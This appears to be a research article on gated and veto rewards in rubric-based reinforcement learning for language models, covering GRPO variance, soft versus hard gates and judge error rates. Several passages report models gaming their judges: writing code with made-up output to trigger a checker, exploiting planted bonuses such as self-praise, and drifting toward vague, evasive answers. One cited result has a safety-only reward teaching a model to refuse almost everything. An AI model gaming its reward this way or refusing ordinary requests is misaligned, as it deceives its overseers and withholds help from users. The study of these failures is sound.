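| 50% | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 0.134 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.387 | 0.1 |

Above about 77% per item, the conjunctive group actually gives the stronger gradient. Below that, it fades quickly.

The conjunctive group also gives the weakest item the largest gradient. If the model satisfies nine items 90% of the time and the tenth 30% of the time, the gradient is 0.387 on the tenth and 0.129 on each of the others. This works only when a single item is weak. With two items at 10% and eight at 90%, passing one weak item usually earns nothing because the other fails, so the gradient on each falls to 0.043, less than half of what a weighted sum would give.

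Real items are rarely independent. If ten items each pass 80% of the time, independence would mean that 10.7% of answers pass all ten. The share is higher when failures cluster in the same answers, and it reaches 80% when all ten items fail on exactly the same answers.

### What a group of eight can teach

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which restores the scale of the signal in any group where rewards differ, but not where every reward is zero. The table shows how often every reward is zero in a group of eight rollouts that each pass with the same probability.

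| Gate pass rate | No rollout passes | Exactly one passes | Two or more pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| 20% | 17% | 34% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3% | 96% |

Groups with a single passing answer teach the model to pass, but nothing about quality. If the passing answer has quality $Q$ and the other seven receive 0, the mean is $Q/8$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,Q/8$. The advantage of the passing answer is

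$$A = \frac{Q - Q/8}{\sqrt{7}\,Q/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

When only one answer in a group of eight passes the gate, normalizing the rewards cancels out its quality score. An excellent answer and a barely useful one receive the same strong reinforcement, while each failing answer gets an advantage of −0.38. At a pass rate of 5%, five out of six groups that contain a passing answer contain exactly one.

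Quality affects the advantages only once a second answer passes. If two answers pass with qualities of 0.9 and 0.3, their advantages are +2.5 and +0.5, and the six failures get −0.5 each. The poor answer still scores above the mean, so training reinforces it too, though much less.

When every answer in a group passes, a weighted sum with a veto still leaves quality differences to learn from, but an all-or-nothing reward gives every answer the same score. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts has no variance in all-or-nothing reward as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the pass rate. With eight rollouts, this is 66% at a pass rate of either 5% or 95%. They consider the lack of variance at high pass rates mostly harmless because the model has already solved those prompts.

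### Zero-variance groups and the rest of the batch

These calculations assume the same pass rate for every prompt. In practice, a model may nearly always pass some prompts and never pass others, so more groups fail completely than if every prompt had the average pass rate. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model earned no reward on 82.9% of prompts from DAPO-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. After one epoch of GRPO, the figure was still 78.2%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it fell only from 79.2% to 77.5%.

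Zero-variance groups also dilute the signal from the others. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text-based environment of household tasks. In a sample of 100 groups of eight attempts, all eight failed in 25 groups and all eight succeeded in 14, so 39% of the groups gave no reward gradient. The training loss is averaged over all rollouts in the batch, so a rollout with zero advantage adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the divisor. If 40% of rollouts have zero advantage, the gradient is 60% as large as it would be without them.

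To test this, Zhai and Wang stopped a group early if its rollouts had taken nearly the same first ten actions, and left it out of the batch. The share of zero-advantage rollouts fell from about 40% to 28%, which should multiply the size of the gradient by 0.72/0.60, or 1.20. They measured 1.16. Training took 10.7% less time, and success on unseen tasks rose from 41.5% to 44.0%, though this difference isn't statistically significant over four seeds.

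They suggest that larger updates caused the possible improvement. This is doubtful, because their optimizer, AdamW, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which largely cancels a constant change of scale. Dilution probably matters more when training also uses a KL penalty, which applies to every rollout and keeps its full strength while the reward gradient shrinks. If two thirds of the groups have no variance, the penalty becomes about three times as strong relative to the reward. If no group in a batch has variance, only the penalty remains, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that the model may then drift or even unlearn on hard prompts.

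*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. This is a cold start, where the model has no successes to reinforce.

A run with many zeros can still be healthy. A 32-billion-parameter model training on competition mathematics earned no reward on about 70% of its steps, and Verma was ready to stop the run. But the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48, and the model was learning steadily from them. Verma therefore recommends logging the share of zero-variance groups from the start, counting those that fail completely separately from those that succeed completely.

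### Secondary rewards behind a gate

A gate can also control only secondary rewards, such as a bonus for citing evidence.

Verma trained a search agent with a reward that summed five terms. The main term was correctness, measured by word overlap with the reference answer. The others rewarded grounding in the retrieved text and penalized tool use, repeated searches and malformed actions. By step 1,000 the training score had reached about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected truncated answers and doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

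The formula given earlier solved this by using a soft gate on correctness to control the extras. The agent could no longer earn points for well-behaved wrong answers, and the hacking stopped. In a later ablation, a run with the plain sum didn't collapse but did worse than the gated version.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar choice with a hard gate in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to rewrite worked mathematics solutions to resemble what the model itself would write, because fine-tuning on such rewrites should do less damage to its other abilities. A rewrite passes the gate if its final answer is correct and a judge accepts its reasoning. It can then earn extra rewards for natural wording and for differing from the other rewrites.

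The alternative, which they call soft shaping, gives the extra rewards to every rewrite. It is an ordinary sum, not a soft gate in the sense of a smooth multiplier. The scores in the table are for models fine-tuned on the resulting rewrites.

| Extra rewards | Rewrites that pass | Mathematics | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for passing rewrites | 75.0% | 21.12 | 43.17 |
| For all rewrites | 71.6% | 19.52 | 42.96 |
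| None | 78.3% | 20.07 | 39.23 |

In mathematics, giving the extra rewards to every rewrite worked worse than giving none, while giving them only to rewrites that passed the gate worked better. Repeat runs in the paper have standard errors of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points on individual benchmarks, so a gap of 1.6 points in the average of five benchmarks is probably not chance.

The gate in this experiment was also easy to pass. The rewriter sees the reference solution, and prompting alone got the same model to produce passing rewrites 66% of the time. With ten rollouts per prompt, groups without a single passing rewrite were probably rare.

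### When a hard threshold did worse

Li and colleagues report a case where a hard gate failed. Their method, GR3, discourages long answers by multiplying the quality score $R$ by a factor $S$ that falls as the answer gets longer. Qwen3-8B, trained on chat prompts with this product as the reward, scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Ordinary GRPO, which has no length control, scored 90.6 with answers averaging 2,343 tokens.

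They compared the product with a reward that applies the length penalty only above a quality threshold $\tau$:

$$r = \begin{cases} R + (S - 1) & \text{if } R > \tau \\ R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every threshold they tried led to lower quality scores than ordinary GRPO, and the answers became shorter than the untrained model's.

A sudden jump in the reward at the threshold is harmful mainly because it magnifies small or random differences, so that answers with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 receive very different rewards. Li and colleagues blame the jump, and Verma gives the same reason for preferring a smooth gate, but this explanation is incomplete because GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward. It needs only the reward's value for each answer, and the expected reward can change smoothly with the model's parameters even if the reward for individual answers jumps.

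The thresholded reward also applies the length penalty only to answers that pass the quality threshold, a flaw most gates don't share. With a threshold of 0.5 and a length penalty of 0.2, an answer with a quality of 0.49 keeps its 0.49, while one with a quality of 0.51 drops to 0.31. Under the product, better quality always raises the reward for an answer of a given length. However, the penalty for an average-length answer in the main chat runs was only about 0.001, so this flaw explains little of the result if the comparison used the same setting.

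The three experiments are more consistent than they first appear. Verma's experiment and the one by Wang and colleagues both compare gated extras with extras that every answer can earn, and gating works better in both. Verma's gate is smooth, although a summary table in the book calls it hard. Li and colleagues compare two gates, and the one that fails puts a fixed threshold on a graded score.

They also show that when the main reward is 0 or 1, the product and the hard gate are the same formula, giving a wrong answer 0 and a right answer $S$. Wang and colleagues use this kind of yes-or-no gate, so their result is compatible with GR3's. A hard gate seems reasonable for a true yes-or-no condition that the model already meets fairly often, if passing earns a bonus. For a graded score, the product needs no threshold. But none of these experiments compares a hard gate with a smooth one for the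 same graded score and bonus, which would be the most direct test.

### Getting past a cold start

A smooth gate doesn't solve a cold start by itself. Verma warns that if correctness is close to zero on almost every rollout, the gate stays nearly shut and the secondary rewards have no influence. The search agent's gate worked because partial word overlap opened it on a meaningful share of rollouts.

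Supervised warm-up, which fine-tunes the model on good answers before reinforcement learning, can raise the pass rate directly. An increase from 5% to 20% would cut the share of groups without a passing answer from 66% to 17%. Verma recommends this step and describes a 313-step run in which the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of worked solutions rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. That accuracy measures imitation, though, and a model that imitates well can still fail a gate when it writes its own answers.

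After the 156 steps at zero reward, Verma restarted with an easier task and made it harder as the model improved, and the reward began to climb. This is only one case, but the reason is clear, since training can't reinforce successes until the model has some. The easier prompts in Yamashita and colleagues' mixed training set probably helped training with their all-or-nothing reward in the same way. Verma also advises deciding before a run when to stop it if no rewards appear, because a few early steps can be enough to reveal the problem, instead of the 156 it took in that run.

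Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, argue that weighted partial credit is most useful early in training, when it can still rank bad, partial and nearly complete answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on questions from scientific and technical documents, with 5 to 10 rubric items per question. The model earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out questions. This shows that partial credit can train a model, but not that it works better than a gate.

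Partial credit can also bring back the compensation the gate was meant to prevent. Agrawal and colleagues limit this risk in mathematics by using partial credit only when every rollout in a group is wrong. A process reward model then scores the individual reasoning steps. Each step receives its own score plus the scores of all later steps, and the method normalizes these totals across the group. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, ordinary GRPO applies without the step scores.

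The paper reports that average accuracy over six benchmarks improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. But the process reward model is least reliable on hard problems, where it gives many correct solutions low scores and where all the rollouts also tend to fail. And because the method adds up scores, a wrong solution with more steps can get a higher total.

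Partial credit must be chosen even more carefully for rubrics. Suppose answers B, C and D from the chest-pain example form a group. None tells the person to call emergency services, so a veto gives them all an advantage of zero. If their weighted sums of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are used as the rewards instead, B gets an advantage of +1.30, and training reinforces a thorough answer that leaves out the emergency call. Grading progress on the critical item itself would be safer, for example by scoring how clearly each answer conveys that the situation is urgent.

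**Resampling.** DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards zero-variance groups after generating them. This keeps them from diluting the gradient but doesn't save the compute spent on their rollouts. To fill a batch with useful groups, the trainer has to sample more prompts. At a pass rate of 5%, it needs about three groups of eight answers to get one with a passing answer, compared with 1.2 at 20%. GRESO, another method that Zhai and Wang describe, uses results from earlier epochs to predict which prompts will be uninformative and skips them before sampling.

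Verma notes that DAPO reported a better score than DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME with half as many training steps. DAPO also changes how GRPO limits its updates, so resampling may account for only part of the gain. The main drawback of resampling is that it drops the prompts on which the model never passes the gate, and for a safety veto those may be the most important ones. RLR3's prompt filter keeps such prompts, but keeping them does not by itself give the model anything to learn from. Larger groups help more directly: at a pass rate of 5%, using 32 rollouts instead of 8 lowers the chance that none passes from 66% to 19%, though it takes four times as much compute.

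**Gates that tighten.** Verma proposes a graded gate at the beginning of training and a hard one once the model sometimes succeeds. In the example, an agent that fills in web forms earns rewards for progress only if a check confirms that the form contains the right values, and bonuses for efficiency only with success or verified progress. Penalties for unsafe or malformed actions apply from the start, whether or not the agent succeeds. If a correctness gate gives every wrong answer zero, with no penalties below that, the reward can't discourage unsafe behavior in wrong answers.

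Verma offers this schedule as a design rule, not as the result of an experiment. A cap would be a simple way to apply it in a rubric reward. In the chest-pain example, the cap could start just below 0.4, so that passing answers always score higher than failing ones, and fall to zero as the pass rate rises.

### Do vetoes make answers evasive?

An answer that says little has few opportunities to make a mistake, so vetoes might teach a model to be vague. Suppose detailed answers have a quality of 0.9 and pass the vetoes 60% of the time. Their expected reward, $J = pq$, is 0.54. Vague answers with a quality of 0.6 that pass 99% of the time have an expected reward of 0.594, so training favors them.

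Vagueness increases the expected reward whenever it raises the pass rate by a larger factor than it lowers quality. If detailed answers pass 95% of the time, vagueness can raise the pass rate by a factor of at most about 1.05, so there is little to gain. The incentive to be vague grows with the number of vetoes, even if each is easy to pass. An answer with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent vetoes has only a 59% chance of passing them all.

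Group normalization makes the problem worse early in training. If a vague answer is the only one of eight to pass, it receives the full advantage of 2.65 despite its low quality, and the detailed answers all receive negative advantages. The bias weakens once detailed answers also pass regularly, but by then the model may rarely write them.

A gate's effect depends largely on what the veto item requires. A ban on invented facts favors saying less, but an answer that says nothing fails a requirement to give emergency advice. The quality score also matters, because an answer that passes every veto item but scores zero on quality still earns no reward.

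Verma, Li and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues did not design their gate experiments to measure evasiveness. The closest evidence comes from safety training. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a reward for safety alone taught the model to refuse almost everything, while one that also counted helpfulness and capped refusals did not. Models learn to evade when evasion doesn't lower their reward. A rubric reward with a veto still rewards quality, so it should encourage evasion less, but how much less is unknown.

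Developers could detect the problem by tracking the gate pass rate and the average quality of passing answers separately. A rising pass rate with falling quality would suggest that the model is avoiding vetoes by saying less. Developers who tracked only the average reward would miss this, since in the example above it rises from 0.54 to 0.594 as the answers get vaguer.

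## How gated items are chosen, and what a wrong verdict costs

A gate lets a single item override the rest of the reward, so someone has to decide which items to gate. They can base that decision on an expert's judgement, a generator model's label, a written policy, a hack observed in training, or a dependency between items.

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, experts write every rubric item, and a model must satisfy all of them. Expert judgement is expensive, and experts can disagree, as physicians did over HealthBench items. OpenAI's safety score follows a written policy, which people can review once and apply everywhere, but the same wording must fit very different requests. CARE gates the hacks it finds during training, so its gates target faults the model actually commits, but the judge needs a reference answer to recognize them reliably. A generator model can label items for thousands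 of prompts at little cost, but its labels are often too generous.

### Essential items that only earn points

Gunjal and colleagues instruct the generator to mark an item essential if its "omission invalidates the response", but they don't use essential items as gates. Their reward adds these items to the rest, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

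Turning all these essential items into vetoes would be a mistake. Many describe a good way to answer, not a condition for a valid answer. The medical dataset has 47,584 essential items for 20,166 questions, or about 2.4 per question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severe acidosis. One of its two essential items requires a recommendation of about 150 mEq, and the other requires the formula for the full deficit, which comes to 780 mEq.

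Suppose one answer satisfies every item except the dose, recommending 500 mEq. Another recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the formula and the calculation. The weighted sum gives the first answer 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, and the second 3.6/5.3, or 0.68, so the answer with the wrong dose scores higher. Vetoes on both essential items would give both answers zero. Only a veto on the dose alone would rank the second answer higher, because it would reduce the first to zero and leave the second at 0.68.

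The generator's instructions also label items inconsistently, giving a sentence such as "The final answer is (B)" as an example of an essential item in one place and of an optional item in another. They ask for pitfalls that begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", although the paper describes pitfalls as positively phrased. The bicarbonate rubric, for example, has a pitfall for an answer that does not mention the risks of overcorrection. A judge that reads this literally marks the item as satisfied when the warning is missing. Answers that do give the warning then lose a fraction of the reward in a weighted sum, and would lose all of it if the item were a veto.

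The ablations test the labels but not a gate. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Items used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All items | 37.2% |
| All items, without importance labels | 38.8% |
| All items except pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential items only | 34.9% |

Training on the essential items alone did worst, so the less important items evidently carry useful information. A veto still uses those items to score answers that pass, whereas this ablation drops them. Importance labels and pitfalls made little difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that pitfalls helped little because a generator can't easily predict a model's most damaging mistakes, and the confusing wording of some pitfalls may have contributed. The gaps are small, and a similar run elsewhere in the paper scored 35.9%, so even the 2.3-point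 loss from training on essential items alone could be partly chance.

The same paper compares training with physicians' rubrics and training with generated ones. Physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, while generated rubrics gave 35.9% when the generator had a reference answer and 32.0% when it didn't. For whole rubrics, access to a reference answer seems to matter more than who writes the items. It is unknown whether this also holds for deciding which items should be vetoes.

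RLR3 checks its gates against the reference answer. Before finishing a rubric, the generator must confirm that the reference satisfies every essential item and correct or remove any item that the reference fails. This catches plain errors, but an item that one reference satisfies may still exclude other good answers. The bicarbonate reference includes the formula, so the unnecessary formula item would pass the check.

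### Gates that follow from a dependency

Some items deserve credit only if another item holds. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds gates from these dependencies. Its method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph for each rubric before training, with arrows from parent items to the child items that depend on them. The graph depends only on the prompt and the rubric, so it is the same for every rollout.

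Let $p_i$ be the judge's score for item $i$, from 0 to 1. GEAR works through the graph from the top and adjusts each score:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents}(i)} \bigl(q_j + (1 - q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

The retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the child's score that survives if parent $j$ fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an "activation" item, which decides whether the child applies at all. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total positive weight:

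$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i q_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i > 0} w_i}$$

In the paper's example, the parent item requires an explanation that a potassium level of 3.9 mmol/L is normal. It is a strong prerequisite for the child item, which requires the conclusion that low potassium is probably not the cause of the symptoms. An answer that reaches the right conclusion without giving the reason might score 0.1 on the parent and 0.9 on the child. The child's score then drops to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. If the two items have equal weight, the reward is 0.18, compared with 0.50 for the plain sum and 0.05 for a hard gate on the child.

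This is a soft gate on part of the rubric. A failed parent reduces credit only for the items that depend on it, so unrelated items can still compensate for the failure.

The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical, writing and legal tasks.

| How the items combine | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 |
| Weighted sum, with the dependencies written into the items | 69.9 |
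| GEAR with random arrows | 65.6 |
| GEAR | 72.6 |
| GEAR with much stronger suppression | 68.0 |
| Hard gating on the same graph | 64.0 |

GEAR's lead over the weighted sum is far larger than the spread of about half a point between its three seeds. The lead also holds for Llama-3.1-8B and with other judges. Random dependencies don't help, so the benefit comes from using the right ones, not from lower scores in general. Writing the dependencies into the items achieves more than half of the gain without a new formula.

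Hard gating did worse than no gating at all, and the version of GEAR with stronger suppression helps explain why. In that version, a child whose parent fails keeps 13% of its score if the prerequisite is weak and almost nothing if it is strong, which is close to a hard gate. Yet it beats the weighted sum, and beats the hard gate by four points. The main remaining difference is that GEAR uses the parent's graded score, while the hard gate first turns it into a yes or no. If an unsure judge gives the parent 0.45 in one answer and 0.55 in another, a threshold at 0.5 removes all of the child's credit in the first and none in the second. With a strong prerequisite, GEAR keeps 56% in the first and 64% in the second.

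The hard gate was also unusually harsh. When the judge passed both parent and child, the gate kept only 19% of the child's credit on average. An ordinary gate would keep all of it unless another parent failed, and 70% of dependent items have only one parent. One possible explanation is that failures cascade down the graph. The comparison is therefore good evidence against hard gating on many linked items with an uncertain judge, but weaker evidence against a single well-chosen veto.

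Errors in the graph also matter. Human reviewers accepted 91.7% of 180 sampled arrows, and the type was right for 87.3% of those, so about one arrow in five is wrong or has the wrong strength. A soft gate limits the effect of these errors.

An example in GEAR's instructions shows a more serious risk. The parent item is that the answer mentions the patient's pregnancy, and the child is a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. The relation is an activation, so the retention factor is 0. If the judge scores the parent from the answer alone, an answer that recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy gets no penalty. A safety penalty should depend on facts in the prompt, which the model can't change by leaving something out of its answer.

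### The arithmetic of false vetoes

Even a well-chosen veto item does harm when the judge gets it wrong. If the judge wrongly fails a sound answer on each of $m$ veto items with probability $\varepsilon$, and the errors are independent, the chance that a sound answer loses its whole reward is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^m$$

| Veto items | 1% error per item | 5% error per item | 10% error per item |
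|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |

If each veto item wrongly fails 5% of sound answers, and these errors are independent, five items wrongly zero 23% of sound answers and ten wrongly zero 40%. The share is lower when the errors tend to fall on the same answers. If they always do, it stays at 5% however many veto items there are.

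The rate of wrong rejections may be higher than 5%. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on medical rubrics. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the more accurate judges, 3.2% of all verdicts were wrong rejections. But only satisfied items can be wrongly rejected, and the untrained model satisfied roughly 30% of the items in that study, so the judge's error rate on satisfied items was probably closer to 10%.

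RLR3's audit of its judge shows how errors on single items add up. Yu and colleagues trained the judge for this task and tested it on 1,000 answers against labels decided by a vote of frontier models. It was right on 95.0% of items but got every item right in only 87.3% of answers, although the rubrics averaged 3.15 items. If errors were independent, the same accuracy per item would give about 85% for rubrics of that length and about 60% for ten-item rubrics. Before training, the judge was right on 71.7% of items and got every item right in 51.9% of answers.

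These figures are not false-veto rates, because they count undeserved passes as well as wrong failures, and they include mistakes on additional items, which change the reward but don't cancel it.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, conclude that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. Suppose a reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The judge wrongly passes a failing answer with probability $\rho^+$ and wrongly fails a sound one with probability $\rho^-$. If the errors are random, the average reward is $\rho^+$ for a failing answer and $1 - \rho^-$ for a sound one. The difference between them, which was 1 with a perfect judge, shrinks to

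$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO learns from this difference. If five veto items each have a 5% false-veto rate and no false passes, $J$ is 0.77. The training signal is weaker but still has the correct direction, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation and changes the signal's scale.

False vetoes therefore mostly waste signal. A sound answer that loses its reward is treated as a failure, and if it was the only one in its group to pass, the group is left with zero variance. Prompts on which the model rarely succeeds may lose the most signal. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

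False passes are more dangerous when the model can repeat them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the right answer, and deliberately added errors to the checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A rule that rejected correct answers in one common format also mostly delayed it, because the model stopped using that format and then learned normally.

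Rules that accepted wrong answers had worse effects. When the checker passed any answer close to the right number, nearly every answer soon earned the reward, and progress stalled. When it passed any answer containing the word "python", the model began writing code with made-up output. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome, because a rare error can become common once the model learns to trigger it.

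Rubric judges have shown the same weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a rubric reward whenever the answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It found a feature sooner when good answers already tended to have it. In the other two settings, the behavior was probably too rare for the model to discover.

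Mahmoud and colleagues observed the process with no planted bias. They examined items for which a medical model had gained credit since the previous checkpoint. With the weak judge GPT-4o-mini, the reference judges rejected 39% of this new credit at first and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, they rejected between 15% and 21% throughout.

None of these experiments used a veto, but a veto should strengthen the incentive to fool the judge. If an answer fails one of ten equally weighted items and satisfies the rest, fooling the judge on the failed item raises a plain average from 0.9 to 1. If that item is a veto, the reward rises from 0 to 1, a gain ten times as large.

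RLR3's audit found weaknesses of this kind. The researchers looked for ways to fool the judge and wrote 250 adversarial answers. Some, for example, gave a complicated expression that supposedly simplifies to the right result but never stated that result. The judge gave undeserved credit to 18.0% of the adversarial answers, compared with 11.5% of answers that discussed the problem without giving a final answer and 1.5% of irrelevant answers.

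Accuracy on normal answers hardly reveals this weakness. When the researchers removed the program that compares extracted values with the target, that accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.3%, but false passes on adversarial answers also rose, to 21.2%. Even with the program, items it checked had more false passes (21.4%) than items the judge scored directly (13.7%). The errors probably arise during extraction, when a language model reports a value that the answer doesn't contain.

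### Testing a candidate veto item

No study evaluates a procedure for choosing veto items. The four tests below are inferences from the evidence on gates and judges, and their numbers are calculations.

The most direct way to test whether failing an item invalidates an answer is to look for a good answer that fails it. Developers could collect several good answers from different people and models, check each against the item, and ask an expert about any that fail. In the bicarbonate rubric, the formula item would fail this test, and the dose item would probably pass if it allows a reasonable range. An item that merely improves an answer can stay in the weighted sum.

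**Is the judge reliable on this item?** The judge's accuracy should be measured on the gated item itself, because a judge that is accurate on most items may be poor on that one. False vetoes and missed failures need separate measurements, both on answers from the model in training. If the judge passes 60 sound answers without an error, its false-veto rate could still be as high as 5%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 sound answers with no errors. The failing answers should include some written to deceive the judge, and the measurements should be repeated during training because the model's answers change.

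The wording of the item also affects reliability. Most of the wrong credit that Mahmoud and colleagues examined went to answers that met part of a compound item, implied something without stating it, or only mentioned the right topic. A veto item should therefore require one explicit thing. For example, "Tells the person to call emergency services now" is easier to judge than "handles the emergency appropriately and explains why".

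**Does the veto apply to every prompt?** A veto that fits only some prompts needs a condition. For example, a rule against mixing languages shouldn't apply to translation requests. Ban and colleagues' image detectors worked less well when they could veto images for every prompt. Developers should decide from the prompt, before training, whether the veto applies. If that depends on the model's answer, the model may learn to avoid the condition instead of the fault, as in the pregnancy example.

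If the current model rarely passes a gated item, it has little to learn from, and a larger share of the passes it gets are false. The table shows how often the judge's passes and vetoes are wrong if it passes 5% of the responses that should fail and vetoes 5% of those that should pass.

| Answers that truly satisfy the item | Passes that are wrong | Vetoes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
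| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 5% × 5% of answers, or 0.3% of passes | 50% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 84% |

When only 5% of answers satisfy the item, half of the answers that pass the gate are failures, and each may receive a large advantage because most of its group scores zero. Partial credit for progress on the item, or a cap, would be safer then. When 99% satisfy it, most vetoed answers are sound. Dropping the item could let the fault return, but vetoes are now so rare that checking each one again takes little extra work.

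The second check should differ from the first as much as possible. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A program or a human reviewer would add more than another similar model. Requiring two verdicts before a veto fires lets more failing answers through, so it suits items where false vetoes are the main problem, rather than items the model has learned to fake.
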